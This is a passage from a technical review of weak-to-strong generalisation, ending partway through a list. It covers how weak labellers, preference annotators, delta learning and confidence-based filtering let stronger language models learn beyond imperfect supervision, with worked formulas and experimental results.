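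Their experiment used a crude labeller for film reviews. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and gave no label if they tied. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained text model. Among negative reviews with a label, 11% of the labels were wrong, but the student's error was only 4%. Among positive reviews with a label, 33% of the labels were wrong, and the student's error was 35%. These are the worst results from five training runs.

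The theory predicted the difference. For negative reviews, Lang and colleagues measured a $c$ of 0.85, so the limit on disagreement is about 0.14, and the student's disagreement was 0.12. For positive reviews, $c$ was 0.50 and the student's disagreement was 0.29, above the limit of 0.25. These values of $c$ are only estimates, because finding the set that expands least is computationally intractable.

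The student also classified the reviews that had received no label because they contained neither "incredible" nor "horrible", or equal numbers of both. Its error on these was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, compared with 50% for guessing. A student that only counts words could instead reproduce the labeller exactly by putting all its weight on those two words. It would then correct none of the labeller's mistakes and do no better than guessing on the unlabelled reviews.

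This account also explains why random label errors did much less damage than the same number of errors made by a weak model in Burns and colleagues' experiments. A randomly mislabelled example almost always has correctly labelled neighbours, whereas a weak model's errors tend to cluster on examples that share a misleading feature.

### A labeller's value depends on the student

If a student filters out some of its labeller's errors, the most accurate labeller is not always the best one to learn from. Suppose that a student can represent the truth and errors in the first of two directions, but not errors in the second. Labeller A has the error vector (1, 0), with a squared error of 1, and labeller B has the error vector (0.1, 3), with a squared error of 9.01. The student's squared error is 1 if it learns from A but 0.01 if it learns from B, because it cannot reproduce B's error in the second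 direction. Li and Cai prove that if a trainer mixes several labellers according to the labellers' own errors, the student's avoidable error can be any number of times larger than with the best mixture.

To choose well, the trainer needs to know which errors reach the student, and unlabelled data cannot settle this. Li and Cai demonstrate it with two possible worlds that look identical to anyone without ground truth. Each input has three independent features $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. Two supervisors give the labels

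$$g_1 = 2u + z + v, \qquad g_2 = -2u + z - v.$$

The truth is $\tfrac12 u + v$ in world P and $-\tfrac12 u - v$ in world N. In both worlds, training on the first supervisor's labels gives the student $2u + z$, and training on the second's gives $-2u + z$.

Each squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients left after subtracting the truth. In world P, supervisor 1's error is $1.5u + z$, so its squared error is $2.25 + 1 = 3.25$. Its student cannot express $v$, so the student's error is $1.5u + z - v$, with a squared error of 4.25. Supervisor 2's error is $-2.5u + z - 2v$, with a squared error of 11.25, and its student's error is $-2.5u + z - v$, with a squared error of 8.25.

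| | World P | World N |
|---|---|---|
| Error of supervisor 1's labels | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of a student trained on them | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Error of supervisor 2's labels | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Error of a student trained on them | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weight on supervisor 1 in a mixture | 5/8 | 3/8 |

In world P, training on supervisor 1's labels produces predictions worse than the labels themselves, while training on supervisor 2's labels produces better ones. In world N, the reverse is true. Without ground truth, a trainer cannot tell the two worlds apart, even by collecting unlimited inputs, comparing the supervisors on all of them and training every possible student. The best mixture of the supervisors for each world has an error of 2, but using it in the other world gives an error of 3. Weighting the supervisors equally gives 2.25 in both worlds, and such a trainer has no method that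 guarantees a lower error.

One correct label is enough to tell these worlds apart, because the truth in world N has the opposite sign at every input. In general, the number of clean labels needed depends on the number of supervisors, not on the size of the student. With $m$ supervisors and $n$ clean labels, the expected extra error from choosing the weights imperfectly is at most $(m-1)\,v^2/n$, where $v^2$ here bounds the mean square of a clean label at any input. Choosing between five supervisors therefore takes few clean labels, even if the student has billions of parameters. The same labels can also train the student directly, and with enough of them, direct training beats any mixture of imperfect supervisors.

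These results hold for squared loss and for students that are linear in their labels, meaning that training on a mixture of two sets of labels gives the same mixture of the two trained students. A linear layer trained on a frozen model meets this condition. Ordinary fine-tuning of a language model does not, unless the model changes so little that a linear approximation is good. All the experiments used synthetic data. In one constructed set of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 when the errors had structure and 0.70 when they had none. Li and Cai leave open how large this difference is for real supervisors.

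### When two models make the same mistakes

The best evidence from language models concerns how much the errors of the weak and the strong model overlap. Two accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of the questions by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with the measure

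$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

If the two models agree on 91% of the questions, $\kappa$ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full measure uses the probabilities the models assign to each option and counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

Goel and colleagues paired four weak models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three strong ones of 7 to 9 billion and trained each pair on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used. The strong model gained more on tasks where its errors before training had less in common with the weak model's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but much of this reflects differences in accuracy between the two models. After controlling for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, which is still statistically significant.

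The weak models in this experiment were weak mainly in that they were smaller. After fine-tuning on ground truth, they averaged 79.2% on the tasks, while the strong models started at 75.1%. Training on the weak labels raised the strong models to 82.5%, and training on ground truth raised them to 86.3%. Part of the gain from weak labels may therefore be ordinary learning from a more accurate teacher.

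To find out what the student had learned from the labels, Goel and colleagues sorted the test questions by whether the weak model and the strong model trained on ground truth got them right. The student correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that only the strong model got right, and it cannot have copied those answers from the weak model. It correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that only the weak model got right, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge that the weak model had and the strong model lacked. That is probably part of the explanation, but the student would be expected to get some of these right anyway, because the questions are yes-or-no and two training runs of the same model can differ on borderline cases. A student that answered correctly wherever either model did would have reached 89.2%.

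The study shows a correlation, and nobody has a way to make a model's errors less similar to another model's without also changing its abilities. However, *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) finds a similar relationship in a mathematical model, where the gain rises as the teacher and student become less alike.

Similarity also affects judges. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without a reference. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B but 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy, and the effect was larger for small judges. A judge that shares the strong model's misconceptions will tend to accept them, which lowers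 its J on the errors that training should remove.

A weak judge from the strong model's own family may therefore be a poor choice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors overlap more when the models share a developer or base architecture, and when they are individually more accurate. Goel and colleagues also found that overlap increased with accuracy among 130 models, even though they compared only models from different developers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. The overlap was greater among the most accurate judges.

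### Repeated rounds of training

Small gains or losses can add up when a model trains repeatedly on its own answers. Without any selection, the usual result is decline. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, prove that a little outside help can be enough not only to prevent this but to make the model almost perfect on its training prompts. Each round of their procedure has four steps:

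1. The model writes $k$ answers to every prompt.
2. A quality check finds the correct answers, and one for each prompt that has any goes into the training data.
3. A weak labeller writes answers to the prompts for which the model had no correct answer. These go into the data unchecked, with a fixed total weight $\alpha$ (here a weight, not an error rate).
4. The model trains on all the data collected so far.

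If at least a share $\beta$ of the labeller's answers are correct in every round, the final model answers a random training prompt correctly with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ after

$$T \ge \frac{\log(2/\varepsilon)}{\beta} + \frac{2\alpha}{\beta\varepsilon} + 1$$

rounds, provided that $k$ is large enough. The guarantee itself holds with probability at least $1-1/T$. Suppose that only 10% of the labeller's answers are correct, the target is 95% accuracy and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The formula gives 58 rounds, and with 7,000 prompts the theorem requires about 170 answers per prompt in each round.

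The procedure works because it retains every correct answer it finds. When the labeller solves a prompt, the model learns to give that answer at least occasionally. With enough samples, the model produces the answer again, it passes the check, and another copy is added to the data. The labeller then works on the remaining prompts, whose number shrinks by a factor of at least $1-\beta$ per round. Amin and colleagues compare this to boosting, which builds an accurate classifier from weak ones by concentrating on the examples they get wrong.

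The theorem rests on strong assumptions that language models meet only in part. One is that the model reproduces its training data exactly, including how often each answer occurs. Large models come close to this on prompts they have trained on many times, but the theorem does not cover new prompts. Another is that the labeller gets a share $\beta$ right on any set of prompts, however hard. Amin and colleagues expect a labeller's success rate to collapse once only the hard prompts are left, although it might hold up if the labeller can spend more effort on each prompt or build on the model's improved attempts.

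The third assumption is that the quality check is perfect (J = 1). Checking against known answers in mathematics comes close to this, but tests for computer programs often miss errors. The theorem therefore covers a weak model whose answers are checked by a perfect judge, which is nearly the opposite of a weak model judging a strong model's answers.

Their experiments with Gemma 2 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, show how much the check contributes. Before training, the model solved 21.9% of the GSM8K test problems. Five rounds of training on its own unfiltered answers lowered this to 15.3%, while keeping only correct answers raised it to 37.1%. Adding the labeller's answers to the unsolved problems raised it to 44.6%. The labeller was another copy of the untrained model, but the researchers used ground truth to select its correct answers where it had any. Even when half of the labeller's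 answers were wrong, the score was 43.8%. On MBPP, the set of Python problems, the labeller improved accuracy on the training problems but made no clear difference on new ones.

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analyse a linear model that generates data, discards what an imperfect verifier rejects and retrains on the rest. The verifier accepts data close enough to its own estimate of the truth, which may be wrong. At first, filtering usually helps if the verifier is good enough, because it removes noise. In the long run, the model converges to the verifier's estimate, whatever the truth is.

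The gains can therefore reverse. Suppose the true value of a quantity is 10, the model's estimates start around 8, and the verifier accepts anything within 3 of 11. In each round, the verifier keeps more of the high estimates than the low ones, so the model's estimates drift upwards. Their error falls from 2 to 0 as they reach 10, then grows to 1 as they settle around 11. A stricter verifier with the same bias changes how fast the estimates move but not where they settle. Yi and colleagues also report early gains that flatten out or reverse in experiments, including one that trained a 135-million-parameter language model to summarise news articles.

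## Weak models as annotators of preferences

Much of what people want from a language model, such as a helpful tone or a sensible refusal, has no single correct answer. Researchers usually treat a person's choice between two responses as the ground truth, but people often disagree. A weak annotator can therefore contradict a human label without being wrong. Its labels could in principle be better training data than human ones, and Tao and Li reported that they sometimes are.

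### A small annotator trained on human choices

Tao and Li began with about 100,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, for which crowd workers had chosen the more helpful and harmless response. They divided the pairs into two parts and hid the human labels in the second. The experiment then had three steps:

1. They fine-tuned OPT-125M on the preferred responses in the first part and then trained it with DPO on the labelled pairs.
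2. They used it to label the second part, preferring in each pair the response with the higher implicit reward. This is $\beta\,h(y)$ from the DPO loss, with the weak model before DPO as the reference.
3. They fine-tuned a larger model on the newly preferred responses and then trained it with DPO on the newly labelled pairs.

The reward measures how much DPO changed a response's probability, not how probable the response is. Suppose DPO raised the log-probability of a long response from −120 to −117 and lowered that of a short one from −40 to −41. The short response is still far more probable, but the annotator chooses the long one because the changes are +3 and −1.

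For comparison, Tao and Li repeated the third step with the hidden human labels. They scored the results with a separate reward model of 7 billion parameters, which stood in for human judgement. OPT-1.3B scored about 2.2 before fine-tuning, 4.84 after training on the weak labels and 4.63 after training on the human ones. Mistral-7B reached 7.90 with weak labels and 7.19 with human ones. Weak labels also roughly matched or beat human labels for OPT models of up to 13 billion parameters and on a second task, summarising Reddit posts. Their results were close to those from human labels even when the annotator had learned from only a sixteenth of the human labels.

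A larger annotator made little difference. Labels from OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B, all trained in the same way, were about equally good for training OPT-1.3B. GPT-4's labels were no better, but GPT-4 was only prompted, so this doesn't show that a small model is a better judge in general.

### Mistakes on pairs that hardly differ

OPT-125M agreed with the human label on only 60.6% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When they disagreed, the reward model scored the weak model's choice higher 44.3% of the time. Tao and Li conclude that a weak model can sometimes surpass human judgement. That may be true of individual pairs, but the reward model scored the human choice higher in more than half of the disagreements, and by 0.36 points on average.

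The size of the differences explains more. Where the two agreed, the preferred response scored 2.27 points higher than the other. The average advantage of the preferred response over all pairs is therefore

$$0.606 \times 2.27 - 0.394 \times 0.36 \approx 1.23$$

with the weak labels. With the human labels, the second term is added instead of subtracted, which gives 1.52. The weak labels thus preserve 81% of the quality difference, although they contradict the human labels on almost two pairs in five. The same number of errors placed at random would preserve only 21% of it.

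Tao and Li tested this by flipping 39.4% of the human labels at random. OPT-1.3B reached only 3.91 with these labels, compared with 4.84 with the weak model's. The weak model's errors did less harm than random ones because they fell mostly on pairs where the choice hardly mattered, whereas in the experiments of Burns and colleagues a weak model's errors did more harm. GPT-4's verdicts were also less consistent on these pairs. When asked ten times about the same pair, it gave its more frequent verdict 66% of the time if the weak model and the human disagreed, and 84% of the time if they agreed.

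### What the comparison with human labels supports

The claim that weak feedback can outperform human feedback needs qualifying, because OPT-125M learned from human labels in the same dataset. The experiment compares using human labels directly with using them through a small model that has learned from other examples. The small model is still useful, because a model fitted to thousands of inconsistent choices may pick up what they have in common and ignore some of the noise.

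The advantage over human labels is also small. Across five random divisions of the data, OPT-1.3B averaged 4.81 with weak labels and 4.67 with human ones, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the scores came from reward models, which have too learned general patterns from many preferences, and so may give higher scores to a model trained on another model's labels than to one trained on individual human choices. When GPT-4 instead compared responses to 100 prompts, the two kinds of training performed about equally well for all five models tested.

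The responses themselves also contributed to the scores. When Tao and Li skipped the fine-tuning on preferred responses and used only DPO, OPT-1.3B reached 3.83 with weak labels and 3.77 with human ones. The fine-tuning added about one point with weak labels, roughly five times the difference in score between weak and human labels in the main experiment.

A small model can learn from a limited number of human labels and then label similar pairs, with little or no loss of quality in the model trained on those labels. These results don't show that the small model could do the same for responses unlike those it trained on.

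### Weighting each pair by confidence

If an annotator errs mainly on near-ties, it makes sense to give those pairs less weight. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić do this in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. They give the weak model a new output layer that produces a single score $s(x,y)$ for each response, and they train it on human-labelled pairs to score the preferred response higher. For a new pair, the response with the higher score becomes $y^+$ and the other $y^-$. They then multiply the pair's DPO loss by

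$$C = 2\left[\sigma\big(s(x,y^+) - s(x,y^-)\big) - \tfrac12\right].$$

If the scores are 2.0 and −1.0, the difference is 3, $\sigma$ gives 0.95 and the weight is 0.91. If the scores are 0.6 and 0.5, the weight is 0.05, so the first pair counts about 18 times as much.

If the annotator's confidence is accurate, the formula weights each pair in proportion to how informative its label is. A label that is right with probability $p$ gets weight $2p-1$, which is the J of a judge that errs with probability $1-p$ on both right and wrong answers.

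But when a confident annotator is wrong, its error gets nearly full weight. In one HH-RLHF pair, the user wants to get away with not paying taxes. The human label favored a response that gave a web address, but the annotator preferred "You can download it from your browser", with a weight of 0.9999.

Afzali and colleagues measured how often a reward model scored the trained model's response above that of its fine-tuned starting model, so 50% means no improvement. With human labels for 30% of the pairs, weighted DPO compared well with ordinary DPO on human labels for all of them:

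| Test | OPT-1.3B, all human labels | OPT-1.3B, weighted, 30% | Qwen2.5-7B, all human labels | Qwen2.5-7B, weighted, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 69.2 | 72.9 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| Helpfulness | 70.2 | 72.7 | 58.5 | 70.8 |
| Both combined | 71.9 | 69.9 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Summaries | 54.2 | 59.5 | 63.4 | 64.4 |

With 20% of the human labels, weighted DPO scored 70.3%, compared with 69.7% for full human labelling. This 0.6-point lead means very little, because each result comes from a single training run. Even for one trained model, scores on three parts of the test set had standard deviations of up to 5 points. More convincingly, when all methods used the same training pairs, weighting beat human labels on average for both model families and all three preference-training methods, by 3.3 points overall.

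The same experiments cast some doubt on the earlier result. Afzali and colleagues rebuilt the annotator of Tao and Li and found that it agreed with human labels on only 52.1% of HH-RLHF pairs, compared with 63.8% for their own. Yet OPT-13B did almost as well with the rebuilt annotator's labels as with human ones (56.7% against 56.9%). The model probably learned little about human preferences from labels this close to chance. The human labels must also have been a weak benchmark, since training on them improved only slightly on the starting model.

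Average agreement with human labels rose only slightly with annotator size, from 62.5% for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to 65.7% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Inconsistent human choices may limit how high agreement can go.

Weighting offers limited protection against bias in the human labels, because the annotator's confidence can be just as high for a bias it has learned as for anything else. When Afzali and colleagues added examples that marked harmful responses as preferred, the strong model's harmlessness score fell from 69.3% with 5% of the data poisoned to 65.1% with 20% poisoned.

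### New responses and new datasets

In self-training, the annotator must compare responses the strong model has just written. Afzali and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-3B. With a separate reward model, its score rose to 85.3% on HH-RLHF and 66.9% on summaries. With the weak annotator, the scores were only 55.1% and 46.2%, and the summary score was below the starting model's.

Model size cannot explain the failure, since the annotator and the reward model each had about 0.5 billion parameters. Afzali and colleagues attribute the failure to the change in the responses, and show that the strong model's answers differ markedly from those in the fixed dataset. They also report that the annotator did better on fixed pairs, but they give two figures for the same model on HH-RLHF, 61.3% and 73.3%, so the size of the drop is unclear.

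In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem with reward models. They trained a teacher with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters on one preference dataset, used it to label more pairs from that dataset, and trained an 8-billion-parameter student on the labels. They then tested the student on other datasets about the same quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness.

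On new pairs from the same dataset, the student was on average only 1.0 point less accurate than a model of the same size trained on the dataset's own labels. On a different dataset, it was 6.4 points behind a model trained on that dataset. The weak labels added only about 1.2 points to this gap, since a student trained on the first dataset's original labels would still have been 5.2 points behind. The student also beat its weak teacher in 22 of the 24 transfers between datasets.

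The results are therefore more a reason for caution about preference data than about weak annotators. One Llama student scored 75.7% on HelpSteer3, the dataset it was trained on, but 54.4% on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Training on HelpSteer3's own labels raised the score on Anthropic's data only to 61.0%. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's data, so "helpfulness" probably means different things in the two datasets.

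Le and colleagues reduced the part of the gap due to weak labels from 1.2 points to 0.2 by penalising the student when its internal representations moved away from those of the pretrained model. The larger part of the gap, which comes from the difference between the datasets, remains.

### Preference pairs without a judge

Preference pairs do not need an annotator if the way they are made already indicates which response is better. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) had a small model write one response and an even smaller model from the same family write the other. They treated the larger model's response as the preferred one, without having any model compare the two.

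They used these pairs to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. The original recipe for this model used responses from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements.

| Preferred over less preferred | Score of the model that wrote the preferred responses | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
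| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original judged pairs | Several models | 63.0 |

In the first row, the trained model improved by 2.1 points although it started more than 11 points ahead of the model whose responses it learned to prefer. Imitating responses from weaker models made it worse.

The size-based label is sometimes wrong because the smaller model occasionally writes the better response. For the best of these datasets, GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of the pairs, and replacing the labels with GPT-4o's lowered the final score only from 63.4 to 62.9. This agreement is much higher than the 60.6% between OPT-125M and human labels, though the two figures are based on different responses and reference labels. Choosing two models of clearly different ability makes the pairs easier to label.

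A version closer to self-training also worked, but the gain was small. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it with the preference labels reversed lowered the original average to 63.2, and training it to imitate its own responses lowered it to 62.7.

### Why a difference can teach more than either response

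Imitation makes a response more probable, including its faults. DPO changes the parameters in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x),$$

so faults that the two responses share tend to cancel. If both responses explain a calculation clumsily but only one checks the result, the pair mainly teaches the model to check.

Geng and colleagues demonstrated this with bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B wrote an average of 5.9 per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, because the model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. Training it to prefer two to three lowered the average to 1.1. The model therefore learns from a preference pair which direction to move in but not where to stop, which is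 helpful for a quality such as accuracy and harmful for most matters of style.

They also proved a version of the idea for logistic regression. Each model is a vector $\theta$ that classifies an input by which side of a plane it falls on, and its error rate is the angle between $\theta$ and the true vector $\theta^*$, divided by 180 degrees. A student that is right 80% of the time is therefore 36 degrees from the truth, while teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time are 54 and 72 degrees away. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it in the direction

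$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert},$$

where $\theta_c$ is the better teacher and $\theta_r$ the worse one. Along the true direction, this difference is $\cos 54° - \cos 72° \approx 0.28$. It is positive, so it points towards the truth even though both teachers are less accurate than the student.

The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors. These errors can outweigh the useful part if they reinforce the student's own, but this is unlikely when there are many dimensions. Geng and colleagues show that, in this example, at least 90% of randomly chosen teacher pairs improve the student if there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

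The possible gain depends on how much the teachers' errors have in common. If all three models err in unrelated directions, the student can improve only from 80% to about 80.2%, and training too long would eventually lower it to 57%. If the two teachers err in the same direction, unrelated to the student's, most of their error cancels and the student can reach about 87%. This may be one reason to pair models from the same family.

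### When the difference is mostly style

A larger difference in quality between preferred and rejected responses does not always improve training. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved until the average difference reached about 0.55 points and then levelled off. Two pairings made the student worse. In both, the preferred responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 14- or 32-billion-parameter model. Training may have taught the student to avoid responses better than its own.

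*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) also reports a failure with weaker pairs. One pairing of a 7-billion- with a 3-billion-parameter search model lowered a stronger student's score by 1.3 points on a question-answering benchmark. Across the study's seven pairings, the preferred answers were right more often than the rejected ones, but in most pairs of answers both were wrong.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a reason why a fixed pair of models can be a poor source of preferences. Suppose that the larger model uses some feature of style in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a share $p_r$. Someone who looked only at this feature could guess the label with accuracy

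$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone predict the label 75% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because every batch contains the same shortcut.

In Curci and colleagues' experiments, OLMo2-1B improved by an average of 4.80 points when it trained on responses from many models ranked by a judge. When it trained on responses from single pairs of models, its average fell by 0.14 points. Geng and colleagues had gained 5.0 points with OLMo-2-7B, so the method may depend on the model being trained as well as on the pair. Even without a judge, using more models to write the responses recovered part of the loss for most of the models tested. Curci and colleagues also note that the developers of Olmo 3 found size-based and judge-based labels complementary.

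The method seems to work for reasoning, but it is less certain why. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B on pairs of answers from a 7-billion- and a 3-billion-parameter model. The result was similar to training on answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 that a program had sorted into right and wrong. In a separate test, they paired solutions from a single model. Every combination of right and wrong solutions raised the average mathematics score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when a wrong solution was preferred to a right one. Lee and colleagues infer that the model learns more from the quality of the reasoning than from the final answer. But part of the gain may come from DPO training on such solutions regardless of which is labelled as preferred, since the test did nothing to ensure that the wrong solutions had better reasoning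 than the right ones.

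## Selecting, weighting and correcting weak labels

Weighting preference pairs by the annotator's confidence helps only if that confidence is higher for correct labels than for wrong ones. Other methods look for better signs of reliability, then drop the doubtful labels, correct them, or combine the verdicts of several weak models. Most need at least a little ground truth.

### Fewer labels or better ones

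Suppose a weak model labels $n$ yes-or-no questions and gets a share $e$ of them wrong at random. As training data, its labels are worth roughly as much as

$$n\,(1-2e)^2$$

correct ones. If it labels 10,000 questions and gets 30% wrong, they are worth about 1,600 correct labels. If a filter can find 4,000 of them with only 10% wrong, those are worth 2,560, so throwing away more than half of the data helps. A stricter filter that keeps 1,000 labels with 2% wrong goes too far, because these are worth only about 920.

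This estimate follows from a theorem that Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag proved in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* (2022), two years before their work on expansion. They show that the student's extra error is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(1-\alpha-\gamma)\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of "yes" labels that are wrong and $\gamma$ the share of "no" labels that are wrong. The theorem assumes that, for a given right answer, the errors have nothing to do with the features the student uses. If they do, collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't average the errors out.

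About 43% of the 6,000 labels that the first filter drops are wrong, so on their own they are worth about 107 correct labels. They do harm only because ordinary training gives them the same weight as the others. If each label had a weight proportional to $1-2e$, where $e$ is its group's error rate, the full set would be worth 2,560 + 107 = 2,667 correct labels. Weighting is therefore slightly better than filtering in principle, but the trainer has to know the error rates.

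To find good labels without ground truth, Lang and colleagues look up each example's 20 nearest neighbours in a pretrained model's representation. They keep the examples whose neighbours mostly have the same label. On seven text datasets with labels from simple rules, such as keyword searches, this improved the student in 61 of 70 comparisons, by 3.65 points on average. They used labelled examples to decide how much to keep, but 100 were about enough.

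Relabelling each doubtful example with its neighbours' majority label, instead of dropping it, largely failed. Where hard examples cluster, most of the weak labels may be wrong, and relabelling then spreads the errors.

A strong model can also learn more from one label than from another that is equally accurate. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) distinguishes easy patterns, which both the weak and the strong model can use, from hard patterns, which only the strong model can use. Suppose a weak model recognises the word "horrible" in film reviews but not irony. If it correctly labels a review that contains both, the strong model can learn from that label what an ironic complaint looks like. A correct label on a review that contains only "horrible" teaches it nothing about irony. Shin and colleagues call the share of examples with both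 patterns the *overlap density* and find that weak-to-strong generalisation tends to improve as it rises.

*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) applied selection to steps of biological reasoning. It sorted the steps by whether several labellers agreed on them and whether the labellers also agreed on similar steps, then chose a balanced mixture that included some steps the labellers disagreed on. A 4-billion-parameter reward model trained on 100,000 selected solutions scored about 64.5 on an unfamiliar cell type, compared with 64.0 for one trained on all 351,000. When the two reward models chose among a different model's answers, however, training on the full set gave the better score, at 70.6 against 68.4 to 69.7. The labellers were not especially weak, since one had 32 billion parameters and all of them used the correct final answer.

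### Predicting which weak labels are right

A model's internal state can contain evidence about whether its answer is right, beyond what its stated confidence shows. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to estimate the probability that a weak model's answer is right. The network's input is the weak model's hidden state, the list of numbers that the last layer computes for the last token of the answer. The network learns from questions with known answers, then scores the weak model's answers to new questions. The strong model trains on the highest-scoring answers.

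In a chess experiment, a network trained on 100 labelled examples scored a right answer above a wrong one 76% of the time, rising to 84% with 1,000 examples and 96% with 50,000. The labelled examples can come from a different dataset, as long as the task has the same format. For general knowledge, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the network on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and used it on five other multiple-choice datasets.

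The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the pairs they tested. In each row, all three kinds of training used the same number of examples.

| Task | Weak model | Strong model | Untrained | Unfiltered weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| General knowledge | OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
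| AIME | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| MATH | Gemma3-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.8 | 43.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-13B | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Filtering nearly closes the gap to ground truth in most rows, but how much the filter itself contributes varies. In the first row, the PGR is 1.00 with the filter and 0.97 without it, and the untrained student would already have a PGR of 0.78. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid counting this existing ability as recovery by measuring from the untrained student's score instead of the weak model's. On that scale, filtering raises recovery from 87% to 101% in the first row. The Llama result is more impressive because the unfiltered labels made that model worse.

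The general-knowledge results may be too optimistic. The network separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, but much less well on the other two datasets, SciQ and SocialIQA. Part of MMLU's large training set comes from ARC and OpenBookQA, so the network had probably seen many of the same questions with their answers.

In chess, one student, Qwen3-14B, did better with filtered weak labels than with ground truth, mainly because of which puzzles the filter chose. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept those puzzles but replaced the weak model's moves with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the weak labels. The filter favoured easier puzzles, but this doesn't fully explain the gain, because random puzzles of the same difficulty gave only 35.9%. About 95% of the weak labels that passed the filter matched the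 official solution, and a chess engine often rated the others higher than the official move.

The researchers also built a chain in which each trained student became the weak model for the next, larger one. A chain starting from Qwen3-0.6B brought Qwen3-14B to 48.2%, compared with 44.1% in a single step and 40.0% with ground truth. Without filtering, the chain reached only 39.1%. The chain still depends on ground truth, because each new weak model needs a new network trained on labelled puzzles. The first weak model also needed 10,000 labelled puzzles before it could write moves reliably.

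The method fails when the format of the task changes. A network trained on chess ranked right answers to multiple-choice questions above wrong ones only 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The user also has to decide how many labels to keep. In the general-knowledge tests, the researchers kept as many labels as the weak model had right answers, up to 2,000, but someone without ground truth couldn't count the right answers.

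For practical use they suggest a small labelled sample from the new task. If $n$ of the sampled answers score above a threshold and a share $\hat r$ of those are wrong, the true error rate above the threshold is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If 3% of 400 such answers are wrong and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is about 9%. This holds for a threshold fixed in advance. Trying many thresholds and taking the best one weakens the guarantee.

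### Treating a weak label as noisy evidence

Filtering leaves each label as it is, but a trainer can also revise labels in the light of other evidence. One of the methods that Anthropic's automated researchers found treats the weak label as a noisy observation of the truth and combines it with the strong model's own prediction. It reached a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences. As Wen and colleagues describe it, the method has five steps:

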